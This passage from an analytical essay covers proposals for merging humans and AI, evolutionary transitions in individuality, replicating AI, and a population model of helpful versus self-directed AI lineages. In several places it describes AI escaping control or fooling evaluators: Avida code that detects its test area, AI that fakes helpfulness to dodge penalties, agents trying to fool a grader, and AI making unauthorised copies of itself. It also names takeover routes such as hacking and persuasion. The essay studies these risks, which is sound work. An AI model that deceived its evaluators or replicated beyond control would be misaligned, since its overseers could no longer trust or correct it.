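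Even an agreement between the US and China might not last long enough. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* considers a deal in which a country that breaks the limits would lose its computing power. Both governments would have to stay convinced that racing ahead is too dangerous, but presidents change and public support may fade. If one side cheated and the other took a few days to decide how to respond, the delay could be fatal. Destroying the cheating country's data centres wouldn't be enough, because its chip factories could supply replacements.

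A slowdown could also delay the implants if it deprived their designers of AI. Buterin suggested a way around this in 2023, when he wondered whether a ban on extremely advanced AI research might exempt biomedical AI. The exemption would have to be narrow, or companies would relabel their general models as medical ones.

### Would enhanced people be any safer?

If enhancement came first, the danger might come from the enhanced people. A dictator with a much better memory and faster access to information would be harder to remove, and Vinge's worry about an elite applies to anyone who got the technology early. Buterin accepts that brain interfaces are dangerous, that the changes may be irreversible and that the powerful may gain most. He argues that all of this would be worse with superintelligent AI that acts independently of people, and that a divide already exists between those who can use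 ChatGPT and those who can't.

The first half of that answer is a fair comparison, but it assumes that people would get enhancement instead of independent AI, when they could easily get both. The second half is weak because not having an implant might shut someone out of a profession, whereas a person without ChatGPT can borrow a friend's phone.

Buterin also wants a security-minded open-source movement to lead the work, so that users needn't trust a company with access to their minds. McConaghy likewise wants people to control their own data, under the slogan "Not your keys, not your thoughts". Open designs would let outsiders look for hidden influence and let somebody else maintain an implant after its maker went bankrupt, but they wouldn't make the implant easier to remove. Buterin noted in 2025 that most of the leading BCI projects were proprietary.

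Enhanced people might also speed up AI. The companies that pay researchers the most are building AI, so much of the extra brainpower would probably go into AI research. A defender of enhancement can reply that AI now does a growing share of that research, so smarter people would make less difference to it than to work that still depends on human judgement, such as deciding what an AI should be allowed to do. I find this plausible but far from certain. It would be more convincing if someone had a way to get enhancement to safety researchers and regulators first, but neither Buterin nor McConaghy offers one.

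The defensive part of d/acc doesn't have these problems, and it doesn't depend on enhancing people before superintelligence arrives. Buterin lists three ways an AI might take over: hacking computers, making a plague and persuading people. Secure software, clean air and better tools for spotting lies would make each of these harder. They would also protect people without requiring them to merge with AI or have brain surgery. A superintelligence might still find a way to take over that nobody had thought to defend against, but cleaner air and safer computers would be worth having even if superintelligence never arrived.

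## Whether humans and AI could become one evolutionary individual

Secure software and clean air would protect people while leaving them separate from AI. According to a more radical argument for integration, this separation can't last, and once institutions depend on AI for nearly everything, people will keep a say in the future only if humans and AI become parts of one organism. The argument relies on cases in biology where separate organisms have merged.

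### The case for a single organism

The argument considers five long-term relationships between people and AI, and rejects four:

- **Adversary.** AI and people fight. Either AI wins and rules, or people win and confine it, so the conflict is only a stage on the way to something else.
- **Slave.** AI obeys orders, and people can switch it off. Companies and governments that let AI plan and set goals outcompete those that don't, so control gradually erodes.
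- **Isolated mind.** AI gives advice from inside a sealed system. Strict isolation makes it much less useful, and if people act on its advice anyway, it isn't really isolated.
- **God.** AI runs infrastructure, finance and culture, and people depend on it. This might last, but nothing would stop the AI from discarding people later.
- **Partner.** People, institutions and AI form a single system that no part can steer without the others' cooperation.

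The partnership is supposed to last because each part needs the rest. Before an AI could move money or launch a weapon, for example, it would need approval from several systems that run different code under human supervision. Designers could also train AI so that it can't perform well without regular feedback from many people, who would hold a veto. The precedent is the mitochondrion, the part of a cell that supplies most of its energy. Mitochondria descend from a free-living bacterium that came to live inside another microbe well over a billion years ago, and the descendants of the two now depend on each other.

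Under this approach, designers would protect people by making sure that AI never stopped needing them.

But the case against the "god" arrangement is that people would lose their influence and perhaps their lives, not that the arrangement would collapse. So the argument shows at most that partnership is the only lasting future in which people still matter, not that this future is likely. The competition that wears down control over an obedient AI would also wear down the partnership, because waiting for approvals is slow and an AI company could remove the need for human feedback in its next model.

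### How separate things become one

An evolutionary individual is a unit that varies, reproduces and passes on its traits as a whole, so natural selection can act on it. Honeybee colonies qualify. They differ from one another and produce new colonies, which resemble the old ones because their bees descend from a single queen. Each bee is also an individual in this sense, and so is each of its cells. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, compares this nesting to Russian dolls.

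Biologists call it a transition in individuality when existing individuals combine into a new, higher-level one. In a fraternal transition, related units join together, as when single cells gave rise to many-celled bodies. The main difficulty is getting the group to reproduce as a group. In an egalitarian transition, unrelated partners join, as the ancestors of the mitochondrion and its host did. Each partner can already reproduce, so the difficulty is getting them to reproduce together in a way that makes the offspring pair resemble the parent pair. A union of humans and AI would be egalitarian, a term that refers to how different the partners are and doesn't imply that they end up equal.

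Selection at one level can conflict with selection at another. A cancer cell that keeps dividing despite signals to stop leaves more descendants than its neighbours for a while, but it may kill the body they all live in.

Natural selection, the usual explanation for complicated traits like reproduction, can't explain how a transition begins, because it can't act on groups until they already reproduce. Rainey's solution to how groups first came to reproduce is ecological scaffolding, in which their surroundings initially cause them to do so. He imagines a pond where microbes can get enough oxygen only by clinging to reeds at the surface. A single cell settles on each reed and grows into a mat, which eventually becomes too heavy and sinks. Then a cell from another mat drifts over and starts a new one. The spacing of the reeds is enough to make the mats reproduce and resemble their parents,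 although no microbe has evolved any ability to form groups.

Once this cycle is running, mats that last longer leave more offspring. The cells may evolve their own ways of keeping the cycle going, and then the mats would no longer need the reeds.

### Selecting for yellow

Rainey reports an experiment in which Dave Rogers and Ellen McConnell took the role of the reeds. They used two strains of the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* that were genetically identical except that one glowed red and the other green. An even mixture of the two looks yellow.

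1. They put the mixture into 60 small wells on a plastic plate.
2. After 48 hours they measured the colour of each community, kept the 30 closest to yellow and discarded the rest.
3. They took two samples of about 100 cells from each of these 30 communities and put each sample into a fresh well, which made 60 new communities.
4. They repeated this for 35 cycles, or 70 days.

In a control experiment, they chose the 30 communities at random.

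Green cells grow slightly faster than red ones. If they left 10 per cent more descendants per cycle, a one-to-one mixture would become about 28 to 1 after 35 cycles (1.1³⁵ ≈ 28). In the control, green cells took over every community. When the experimenters selected for yellow, yellow communities survived to the end because selection among communities overcame selection among the cells inside them.

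The communities inherited their colour imperfectly, because 100 cells drawn from an even mixture will often include as few as 45 green ones or as many as 55. Rainey expects that with enough time the cells would evolve ways to correct this. One strain might stick to the other, swallow it or take over its colour gene. In computer models, communities evolved such corrections and kept resembling their parents after the modellers removed the scaffold. The experiment shows only that an outside selector can hold a partnership together, not that the partners came to need each other.

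### An AI handed down from parent to child

Rainey considers a fraternal transition among humans almost impossible, because societies don't produce offspring societies the way beehives do. A government could act as the outside selector, but it would have to assign people to groups, forbid them to move or to have children outside the group, and split successful groups in two. He thinks people would defect from such a scheme unless someone kept enforcing it.

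A union with AI would take much less. In his thought experiment, the law requires everyone to have an AI device, and when people have a child, the contents of their device go onto a new one for the child. The child inherits the parents' genes along with software that has learned from the parents over years of use. Human–AI pairs would then vary, reproduce and resemble their parents, without anyone having to build AI into human DNA.

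Suppose one family's AI nudges its users towards marrying young and having many children, and another's nudges them towards long careers. If children inherit these AIs, pairings of people and AIs like the first family's will become more common, whether or not anybody wants that. Selection would also favour pairs that work well together, so people and their AIs might come to depend on each other until nobody needed the law. In a shorter essay for the magazine *Max Planck Research*, Rainey (2023) adds that he expects the partners to become physically closer, and that future personal AI may well be connected to the body.

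Parents already pass on old phones with their apps and subscriptions, as people have long passed on hammers. Rainey accepts that hammers and their users also shape each other, but he thinks AI could produce mutual dependence much faster because, unlike a hammer, it can learn from its user and respond within seconds.

He calls such transitions "imminently realizable". This is true of the law, which a government could pass next year, but misleading about the evolution that is supposed to follow. Bacteria completed 35 cycles in 70 days. At 25 years a generation, 35 human generations would take 875 years, and AI will have changed beyond recognition long before then. An AI can adapt to its user within days, but that is learning, which doesn't require selection to act on the pair.

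Inheritance would also be weaker than the thought experiment suggests. Breeders estimate how much a trait will change in one generation with the formula

*R* = *h*² × *S*

where *S* is how far the parents differ from the population average, with larger families counting for more, and *h*² is the share of that difference that reaches their children. If the parents score 10 points above average on some measure of reliance on AI, and their children inherit 80 per cent of the difference, the next generation's average rises by eight points. But an AI company can send the same update to every device. If that erased most of the differences between families and left *h*² at 0.1, the average would rise by one point. Rainey replies that hardware and operating systems can change as long as the part that has learned from the family survives. That depends on the company's choices, and the company might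 have little reason to preserve what a grandmother's assistant knew.

Rainey worries more about deliberate interference. A state, church or party could require its followers to use an AI trained to advance its aims, and their children would inherit that AI. An AI might even demand that its users not use any other AI.

### Three routes to a composite

Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, asks what happens when a lineage produces something new from within itself. Usually the new thing remains part of the lineage, as copied genes have, or a tool, as human language has. Occasionally it becomes a separate lineage. The facial tumours that spread among Tasmanian devils, for example, began as one devil's cells and now evolve independently, harming the devils. A third possibility is that the new thing becomes part of how its makers reproduce. Rainey calls this an autogenic transition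 and describes three ways AI might bring one about or come close to it.

AI could persist without replicating. Developers retrain a model and keep the improvements, so it accumulates changes but leaves no offspring. Rainey puts today's large language models in this category. Such a system could still influence human evolution, for instance by affecting who meets whom. But no human–AI pairs would descend from earlier pairs, so humans and AI would not form a composite individual. They would come close if institutions allowed people to have children only when paired with a particular AI.

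AI could also replicate, vary and evolve by itself and then form partnerships with people, much as two microbes once did with each other. The partners could become a true composite individual if their reproduction became tied together. Their interests might conflict, so the partnership would need some way to punish cheating or to let each side choose its partner. The partnership's success would depend partly on whether selection favours AI that helps people.

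The remaining route is the inherited AI of the 2023 thought experiment. Rainey considers this the clearest candidate because, from the start, new human-AI pairs would descend from existing ones.

This classification narrows a claim Rainey made a year earlier with the evolutionary biologist Michael Hochberg. *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (Rainey and Hochberg, 2025) proposed that humans and AI could become an individual on which selection acts as a whole, giving the example of a worldwide AI that doesn't replicate. In the 2026 paper, such an AI only creates conditions that favour a transition. Bownds (2025), in a blog post with the same title, reads the earlier paper as suggesting that competition between cultures could become competition between combinations of culture and AI. Rainey's objection to fraternal transitions applies here, because cultures don't leave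 offspring cultures the way colonies do.

How to classify today's AI depends on what counts as reproduction. Even if Lo and Zhao are right that model lineages already replicate, that copying is not yet tied to human births, so humans and AI do not yet form a composite individual.

Companies might become composites sooner than families would. Companies vary and compete, but they rarely reproduce. If a company's routines, knowledge and staff training were stored in a portable AI, someone could copy the AI to a new city and hire new people to work with it. The copies that most reliably produced further copies would spread. A restaurant franchise already works a little like this, although people at head office decide when to open a branch. Rainey credits the idea of companies reproducing through AI to Thore Schönfeldt of the University of Vienna, whose paper *A Major Evolutionary Transition in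 Individuality through Replicating Augmented Collective Intelligence Organisations* develops it.

A company could copy itself within months, so this version avoids the problem of slow human generations. It is also more worrying, because Rainey expects such companies to hire and keep people who comply with the AI's routines. An employee could still resign, but the company would replace them with someone more compliant, and the next copy would be built around similarly compliant people.

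### The mitochondrion's place

Rainey also uses the mitochondrion as a precedent but draws the opposite lesson. In every known transition, the parts have lost autonomy. Genes on a chromosome no longer copy themselves independently, and most of the cells in a body have given up reproducing so that a few can become eggs or sperm. When the two microbes merged, one became the nucleus, which holds most of the cell's genes and directs its activity. The other became the mitochondrion, which lost most of its genes and came under the control of the nucleus.

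Evolutionary theory does not guarantee that the partner who starts a transition will be in control at the end. Control goes to whichever part is best placed to coordinate reproduction, development and the flow of information, and that part need not be the human one. People could become like mitochondria, essential but subordinate. AI's origin within the human lineage "would confer no protection", in Rainey's words, because selection on the composite does not depend on where its parts came from.

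Rainey accepts the biology behind the single-organism argument, that the partners came to need each other and that their union has lasted. The argument is that people would therefore survive such a union, while Rainey asks who would run it. The precedent is evidence against the steering premise, because a mitochondrion doesn't set the cell's goals and can't leave.

Even mitochondria are safe only while they are useful to the cell. The single-celled organism *Monocercomonoides* has no mitochondria, although its ancestors did. It gets its energy in other ways, and genes acquired from bacteria took over another essential job that mitochondria had done. Cells and mitochondria have depended on each other for more than a billion years in most lineages, but that dependence ended in this one when a substitute became available. AI designers would be deliberately looking for substitutes for what humans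 contribute.

Another biological point in favour of the single-organism argument is that a brain that kept damaging its body's cells wouldn't last, because cells under harmful conditions die or cause inflammation. A central AI would likewise have to treat people well enough to keep their cooperation. But bodies kill billions of their own healthy cells every day as routine maintenance. Evolution can favour this because a skin cell shares its genes with the eggs or sperm that pass them on. People and AI share no genes, so an AI that sacrificed people wouldn't pass on their genes for them.

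Still, we can't predict from this analogy what would happen to people. Unlike the microbes, humans could foresee a merger and make rules about it. They would also begin with control over having children, which is a strong position in any evolutionary partnership, but they could gradually lose some of that control. *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, notes that AI systems already influence people's choice of partner. It also describes a possible future in which humans handle reproduction and supply energy while AI manages information. The human role would then be similar to the mitochondrion's.

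Rainey thinks people today would be horrified by such a union, but that its members would be barely aware of the independence their ancestors had. They might be content, like Butler's well-kept horses, but that wouldn't show that the union had been a good choice.

### One individual, two minds

Even a complete evolutionary transition wouldn't guarantee that humans and AI become one new kind of mind, the outcome predicted in the single-organism argument. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, argues that selection can act on a group as a unit without the group sharing any thoughts, as happens in many biological collectives. A person and an AI could also become closely joined in thought without ever reproducing together.

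Shi describes five levels of integration. At the first, AI is a tool that people can put down without changing how they think. At the second, it supports a mental process, such as remembering, while the person still sets the goals and judges the results. At the third, the person and AI develop stable routines in which each responds to the other. At the fourth, they have a shared history, so what they do next depends on records of what they have done before. Shi thinks the first two levels are common today, the third is emerging, and the fourth may be possible with AI agents.

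The fifth level would be a joint mind. A woman might, for example, have discussed her life with the same AI for 20 years. If she just uses it to look up an old quarrel, the AI is only supporting her memory. For the two to form a joint mind in Shi's sense, her later recollections would have to change the AI's record, and the record would have to change how she remembers the quarrel. The shared version would also have to last, affect her plans and feelings as well as her conversation, and remain open to correction in light of her own goals. Nobody has shown that this happens with any current system.

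Shi chose these criteria for a theory of human thought, and other philosophers would choose different ones. Distinguishing a shared mind from an evolutionary individual is still useful, because people hope that sharing a mind with AI would keep it acting in their interests. An evolutionary transition could tie the survival of people and AI together without giving them common goals or even a common memory.

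Shi also recommends that users remain able to accept, reject, reinterpret or delete whatever the AI stores. This would help people refuse or undo some of an AI's influence at any level.

### Taking away the scaffold

Even biologists who study evolutionary transitions consider all this speculative. *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions*, the introduction to the journal issue that carried Rainey's 2023 paper, calls this line of enquiry more speculative than the others in the issue. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026) says the 2026 paper sets out conditions for a transition without predicting one. It also announces a workshop on the topic in Plön, Germany, in November 2026, which doesn't appear to have published any results yet. ProSocial World's *Evolving AI*, which announces an October 2026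 meeting at Harvard, goes further and presents AI as a major transition of the same kind as the origin of cells.

Rainey and Hochberg think the outcome depends less on the technology than on how governments and institutions shape people's relationship with AI. According to the Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025), they want people to steer towards cooperative integration while maintaining human agency. Integration and agency may be hard to combine if parts lose autonomy in every evolutionary transition. Hochberg, who is calmer about this than Rainey, told the Max Planck Institute that such a change would be "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening", since past transitions led to more complex and stable forms of organisation. But a stable whole can still have parts without autonomy, as a cell does with its mitochondria.

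The theory suggests that a transition could be prevented by removing any one of the three things a composite needs, which are variation, reproduction and inheritance. A law could break the inheritance by giving every child a new AI and letting them change it whenever they liked. Employment law could protect staff who overrule a company's AI, so that copied companies couldn't simply select for staff who obey it. These rules would be easiest to adopt now, while nobody's livelihood depends on an inherited AI. But they would leave a separate AI in existence and wouldn't stop AI from replicating without people.

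### AI that evolves without people

In April 2026, Müller, Steels and the evolutionary biologist Eörs Szathmáry warned that AI may soon meet all the conditions for Darwinian evolution. They see the main danger in replicating AI, which Rainey treats as a possible partner. Szathmáry, who co-wrote the book that made major transitions a central topic in biology, fears a transition in which AI replaces people or at least dominates them.

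In the "breeder" scenario, people decide which AI systems get copied, as farmers choose which cattle to breed. In the "ecosystem" scenario, systems copy themselves in an open environment, and those that copy themselves best spread. Selfish replication then leads to cheating, parasitism and deception, even in very simple systems. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives the example of the rabies virus, which manipulates mammals without having any intelligence.

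Breeding is safer but may not stay safe. Farmers could make animals easier to control partly because the traits they wanted, such as more milk, didn't help a cow escape. AI developers select for intelligence, which helps an AI deceive people and escape.

The computer scientist Charles Ofria saw a simple version of this in Avida, a program in which small pieces of code, none of them remotely intelligent, copy themselves and mutate. According to Rainey's magazine essay, Ofria wanted to stop the code from evolving to copy itself faster. He moved each mutant to a separate test area, measured its speed and deleted it if it was faster than its parent. Before long, mutants evolved that detected the test area, paused there to pass the test and then went back to copying quickly. Ofria varied the test area at random to make it harder to detect, but mutants then evolved that copied quickly only some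 of the time, which gave them a chance of passing.

Müller and colleagues conclude that control over AI reproduction must be complete, because imperfect control selects for whatever escapes it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. A little arithmetic shows when this is true. If each AI system attempts *n* copies of itself and controls block a fraction *c* of them, it leaves on average

*n*(1 − *c*)

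copies. With 50 attempts and 99 per cent blocked, that is 0.5, so the population dies out. If a variant appears that gets past the controls slightly more often, and they block only 97 per cent of its copies, it leaves 1.5 and spreads. Imperfect control can therefore work if no such variant arises in time. Smallpox vaccines were imperfect and still eradicated the virus. But AI may be harder to contain than a virus, because it could redesign itself instead of waiting for a lucky mutation, and could pass on what it had learned.

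The philosopher Maarten Boudry agrees that uncontrolled evolution would be a serious threat, but thinks Müller, Steels and Szathmáry overstate how close it is. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), another sceptical response, accepts their point that the debate pays too much attention to human-level intelligence. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), the three researchers cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly told to, and others in which they broke into computers to make unauthorised copies. They concede that evolution hasn't produced these abilities, so Boudry's view of the present still stands. Their stronger argument is that breeders can test only how an AI behaves, and a test may miss a rare but catastrophic failure. That would be a problem even if AI were still decades from evolving in the wild.

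Regulators would need a way to tell a breeder scenario from an ecosystem before the difference became obvious. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose assessing whole AI systems, including the software around the model, for their ability to evolve, and using measurable thresholds to decide when controls should apply. For example, an inspector might check whether a system can start copies of itself, whether the copies keep changes the original made, and whether the more successful copies get more computing power. An ordinary test of the model's abilities could miss all of these.

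## A population model of humans and AI that depend on each other

As long as AI systems need people to repair them, evolution might favour the ones that treat people well over the ones that harm them, because they might get more repairs and spread. Lo and Zhao built a population model to find out when this would happen. In the model, AI's need for people isn't enough to make it helpful. People also have to direct their repairs towards the AI that has helped them, and both AI's need and people's care in choosing can fade. This matters for any merge meant to keep people safe by making AI depend on them, as in the single-organism argument.

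### Instances, shocks and repairs

An *instance* in the model is a fixed amount of computing power, enough to run one copy of a standard AI. A *lineage* is all the instances that share a way of behaving, such as the copies of one company's model family. An AI generation is one cycle of training and deployment. Each cycle takes three months to a year, so 25 to 120 AI generations fit into one human generation.

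In each generation, an instance either puts everything it earns into making more instances, which Lo and Zhao call "self-directed", or spends a fraction *c* of its earnings on a service to people, such as public-health work. They call the second option "aligned", though "helpful" is a clearer word.

Occasionally a *shock*, such as a fault in the model, a power shortage or a coordinated shutdown, hits every instance of a lineage at once, because they share the same weights and infrastructure. Instances then survive only through *restoration*, by people or by the lineage itself. *Targeting* is how accurately people choose which instances to restore. With an accuracy of *s*, they restore a helpful instance with probability *s* and a self-directed one with probability 1 − *s*. At *s* = 1 they restore only helpful instances, and at *s* = ½ they treat both kinds alike. The difference between the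 two probabilities is *r* = 2*s* − 1.

An instance leaves on average this many copies in the next generation:

| | Shock (probability *p*) | Normal generation (probability 1 − *p*) |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | *s*h_H + h_A | *m*(1 − *c*) |
| Self-directed | (1 − *s*)h_H + h_A | *m* |

Here h_H is the number of copies that human restoration adds for an instance that receives it, h_A is the number the lineage can restore by itself, and *m* is what a self-directed instance produces in normal times. Being helpful puts an instance at a disadvantage in every normal generation and benefits it only after a shock.

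### Why a mixture grows fastest

The reasoning comes from an earlier model of animal behaviour in *An Evolutionary Model of Bounded Rationality and Intelligence* (Brennan and Lo, 2012), in which animals nest either in a valley or on a plateau. The chance of a sunny day is 75 per cent. On sunny days, a valley nest produces three offspring and a plateau nest produces none. On rainy days, the valley floods and the results are reversed. An animal that always chooses the valley gives its own young the best chance, but if a whole population does this, the first rainy day wipes it out.

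Brennan and Lo simulated five such populations, each starting with 10 animals. The population that always chose the valley grew to nearly 16 million in 13 generations and died out in the 14th. The one whose members chose the valley 75 per cent of the time had only 31,000 animals in generation 13, but 174 million by generation 25.

The mixed population won because growth compounds. A population that triples and then falls to a third of its size is back where it started, although the average of 3 and ⅓ is well above 1. Long-run growth depends on the average logarithm of each generation's growth factor, since logarithms turn multiplication into addition. A generation with no survivors has a growth factor of zero, whose logarithm is minus infinity, so no number of good generations can offset it.

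All this requires the valley nests to share the same risk. If each nest had its own weather, some valley nests would always survive, and the population that always chose the valley would grow fastest.

*Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) applies the same reasoning to copies of an AI that must either finish a task or obey a rule of conduct. If the environment rewards finishing the task in 80 per cent of generations and obeying the rule in the rest, the lineage grows fastest when 80 per cent of its copies finish the task. Each copy then earns a reward 68 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent if it always finished the task.

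In Lo and Zhao's model, a lineage in which a fraction *f* of instances is helpful has an average log growth of

*G*(*f*) = *p* log[(1 − *s*)h_H + h_A + *f r*h_H] + (1 − *p*) log[*m*(1 − *fc*)]

The first term is growth after a shock, which rises with *f*, and the second is growth in normal times, which falls with *f*. The best balance is easiest to find when people target perfectly and the lineage can't restore itself, so that *s* = 1 and h_A = 0. A small increase in *f* then raises the first term at the rate *p*/*f* and lowers the second at the rate (1 − *p*)*c*/(1 − *fc*). The balance is best where these rates are equal, at *f* = *p*/*c*. The lineage then gives up a fraction *fc* = *p* of its normal growth, so if a shock has a 2 per cent chance, it gives up 2 per cent of that growth to protect itself.

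Without those simplifications, the share of helpful instances that selection favours is

*f*\* = *p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*)/*r* − (1 − *p*)(h_A/h_H)/*r*

with any result below 0 counting as 0 and any result above 1 as 1. The first term is the value of insurance, which is higher when shocks are common and helping is cheap. The second subtracts the restoration that people give to self-directed instances by mistake, since a lineage gets that without paying for it. The third subtracts the lineage's ability to restore itself, which makes human restoration less valuable.

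Suppose a shock comes in one generation out of 50 (*p* = 0.02) and helping costs 5 per cent of an instance's earnings (*c* = 0.05):

- With perfect targeting and no self-repair, *f*\* = 0.02/0.05 = 0.40.
- If targeting is 90 per cent accurate, then *r* = 0.8 and the second term is 0.98 × 0.1/0.8 ≈ 0.12, which leaves about 0.28.
- If the lineage can also restore a fifth as much as people can (h_A/h_H = 0.2), the third term is 0.98 × 0.2/0.8 ≈ 0.25, which leaves about 0.03.

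So selection would make 40 per cent of instances helpful under ideal conditions, and about one in 30 after two fairly modest changes. Selection is also weak in the ideal case, where a lineage with 40 per cent helpful instances would outgrow an entirely helpful one by only about 1.2 per cent per generation, though it would typically be more than three times as large after 100 generations.

Butler's conjecture left out targeting, meaning whether the people an AI lineage helps direct their own help back to that lineage. Suppose a lineage's public-health work saves many lives, and some of the survivors become engineers who repair data centres. If they repair every AI alike, rival lineages benefit as much as the one that did the public-health work. At *s* = ½, selection favours no helpfulness, however badly AI needs people.

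### How accurate people must be, and how dependent AI must be

Selection favours some helpfulness only if targeting is more accurate than

*s*_min = [(1 − *p*)*c*(1 + h_A/h_H) + *p*] / [(1 − *p*)*c* + 2*p*]

In the example, the accuracy threshold for people is 78 per cent if the AI can't restore itself, and 89 per cent if it can restore itself a fifth as much as people can. People have to be more accurate when shocks are rarer. If the AI can't restore itself, the threshold rises from 78 to 92 per cent when shocks come once in 200 generations instead of once in 50. More reliable AI would therefore have less reason to be helpful, because it would rarely need people to restore it.

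Nobody has measured how well people would do at this. The people who tried to spot fake hotel reviews fell short of 78 per cent even with an AI's help. That is a different task, and institutions with time and instruments could do much better, but the result shows the standard isn't trivial. It might be especially hard to meet when the AI is better at the work than the people judging it.

The other threshold concerns AI's ability to do without people. Helpfulness survives only while h_A/h_H is below

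*h*_max = *rp*/[(1 − *p*)*c*] − (1 − *s*)

In the example, this is about 0.23 with 90 per cent accuracy and only 0.41 with perfect targeting. The incentive to help people can therefore disappear long before AI becomes self-sufficient, while people still do most of the repairs.

### How the incentive disappears

Lo and Zhao describe three ways in which AI or people could cross these thresholds without anyone planning it.

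A lineage might restore itself by building backup systems instead of relying on people. Both helping people and building backups reduce growth now to improve survival later, so selection favours whichever adds more survival for the same loss of growth. Each unit of growth given up to help people yields *r*h_H/*c* units of restoration, which is 16 in the example if h_H is 1 and targeting is 90 per cent accurate. Once self-repair yields more than 16, the helpful share drops straight to zero instead of declining gradually, and the lineage gives up growth for self-repair instead.

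AI might also become too numerous for people to look after. Suppose a lineage can restore 5 per cent as much as people can. If the number of instances grows fivefold and people's total repair capacity stays the same, each instance gets a fifth as much human restoration, and h_A/h_H rises to 0.25. This exceeds the threshold of 0.23, even though the AI's own technology hasn't improved. If the AI can keep growing without human restoration, the helpful share eventually falls to zero and stays there. If it can't, later shocks may cut its numbers enough to make human restoration worth having again. A software patch that repairs every copy at once would avoid this problem, but hardware and electricity have to be divided among the instances.

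People might also stop directing their help to the AI systems that behave well. Finding out which systems do so takes effort, while everyone enjoys the benefits. In the example, if the people who check are always right and the rest choose at random, more than 55 per cent of people must check before selection favours any helpfulness. If those who check are 95 per cent accurate, the figure rises to 61 per cent. When everyone benefits equally, people who don't check do better than those who do, and checking dies out. If the people who check keep some of the benefit for themselves, checking can survive, but only once enough people are already doing it.

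Lo and Zhao treat checking as a trait that people inherit, which would take many human generations to spread or die out. The same temptation could affect customers and governments much sooner. But societies pay for many things that benefit everyone. Few people inspect restaurant kitchens themselves, because taxes pay for inspectors. A public agency could evaluate AI in the same way, and it wouldn't need most of the population to take part if it controlled enough of the resources that AI needs.

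A harder problem is that the people who restore AI may not be the people it affects. A company that owns a damaged model has a commercial reason to restore it if it earns money, whether or not it has benefited anyone else. Brennan and colleagues stress that selection favours whatever the environment rewards, and that a badly designed environment can produce bad conduct as effectively as a well-designed one produces good conduct. For example, flattery will spread if people mostly restore the AI that flatters them.

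### When some help is too little

Even if AI stays partly helpful, people could still die out. Lo and Zhao write the growth of the human population over one human generation as

*I* = γ + Λ[*f*β₊ − (1 − *f*)β₋]

where γ is how fast people would multiply without AI, β₊ is the benefit of helpful AI activity and β₋ is the harm of self-directed activity. Λ is people's exposure to AI, which rises with the number of AI instances per person. *I* and γ are again logarithms, so 0.1 means growth of roughly 10 per cent.

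As an invented example, suppose γ is 0.1, β₊ and β₋ are both 0.5, and exposure rises towards a limit of 1. If 28 per cent of instances are helpful, the bracket is 0.14 − 0.36 = −0.22. While exposure is only 0.2, the human population still grows by about 0.1 − 0.04 = 0.06. At full exposure the growth rate is 0.1 − 0.22 = −0.12, and the population shrinks by about 11 per cent each generation. Early growth in the human population would therefore be poor evidence that the arrangement was safe.

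The share of helpful instances needed to prevent this decline is

*f*_req = (β₋ − γ/Λ_max) / (β₊ + β₋)

where Λ_max is the limit of exposure. It comes to 0.4 with these numbers. If selection favours a smaller share and the AI population can outgrow the human one without human restoration, the human population shrinks towards zero.

The outcome may depend on luck when a larger human population can also provide more restoration. More people then make helpfulness more worthwhile for AI, and more helpful AI lets the human population grow. A decline in either likewise reinforces a decline in the other. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 simulations with identical starting conditions and different random shocks. Within ten human generations, the helpful share of AI had risen above the required level in 52 per cent of runs. In one successful run, AI suffered five shocks during the first human generation, compared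 with only one in a run where people died out. In the latter run, the AI population grew large before it had become helpful enough.

The result most favourable to Butler is that, in the model, an AI with no ability to restore itself can't drive people to extinction, even if it isn't helpful enough to let them thrive. As people decline, they can repair less, so each shock destroys more of the AI. Its numbers fall and it does less harm, so people recover.

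The model rules out permanent decline to nothing, but this is weaker protection than it sounds because billions of people could die before the population recovered. In one simulated case, AI grew, people declined, AI collapsed, people recovered, and then AI began to grow again. The simulated populations also can never reach exactly zero, whereas a real population that became small and scattered enough might not recover.

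### Why harsher penalties can backfire

People don't have to wait for shocks, because they currently decide which AI systems to deploy and fund. Lo and Zhao model this control as a penalty that removes a fraction π of an instance's copies if evaluators judge it self-directed. Leaving out shocks and rewards, they compare four kinds of AI: one that is openly self-directed, one that is helpful, one that is self-directed but uses resources to look helpful, and one that uses resources to replicate where people can't restrict it.

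In their example, helping costs 10 per cent of an instance's growth, faking costs 15 per cent and escaping costs 20 per cent. Evaluators misjudge 10 per cent of both helpful and openly self-directed instances. The growth of each kind, compared with an instance that pays no cost and no penalty, is:

| Penalty | Self-directed | Helpful | Faking | Escaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
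| 30% | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 0.19 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

Helpful AI grows fastest only if the penalty for open self-direction is between about 12 and 56 per cent. Below that range, the penalty is too small to stop openly self-directed AI from growing faster. Above it, AI that fakes helpfulness grows faster, because evaluators mistakenly punish one in ten helpful instances but never catch the fakers.

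Better evaluation would make harsh penalties less risky. If evaluators in the same example misjudged only 5 per cent of instances, helpful AI would grow fastest under any penalty above about 11 per cent, including a total ban on copying. But if faking or escaping were no harder than helping, no penalty would favour genuine helpfulness as long as evaluators made any mistakes. Making faking harder would then help regulators more than raising the penalty.

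This complicates Müller and colleagues' conclusion that control over AI reproduction must be complete. Trying to achieve complete control with an imperfect test could fill the population with AI that merely passes the test. Lo and Zhao's assumption that the fakers fool every evaluation is pessimistic, though OpenAI's agents did try to fool their grader.

Effective controls may have little lasting effect once they end. If people then treat all AI alike and helping reduces growth by 5 per cent, an entirely helpful lineage shrinks by 5 per cent relative to a self-directed one in each normal generation. After 50 such generations, roughly one human generation, its relative size would be 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.08 of its starting value.

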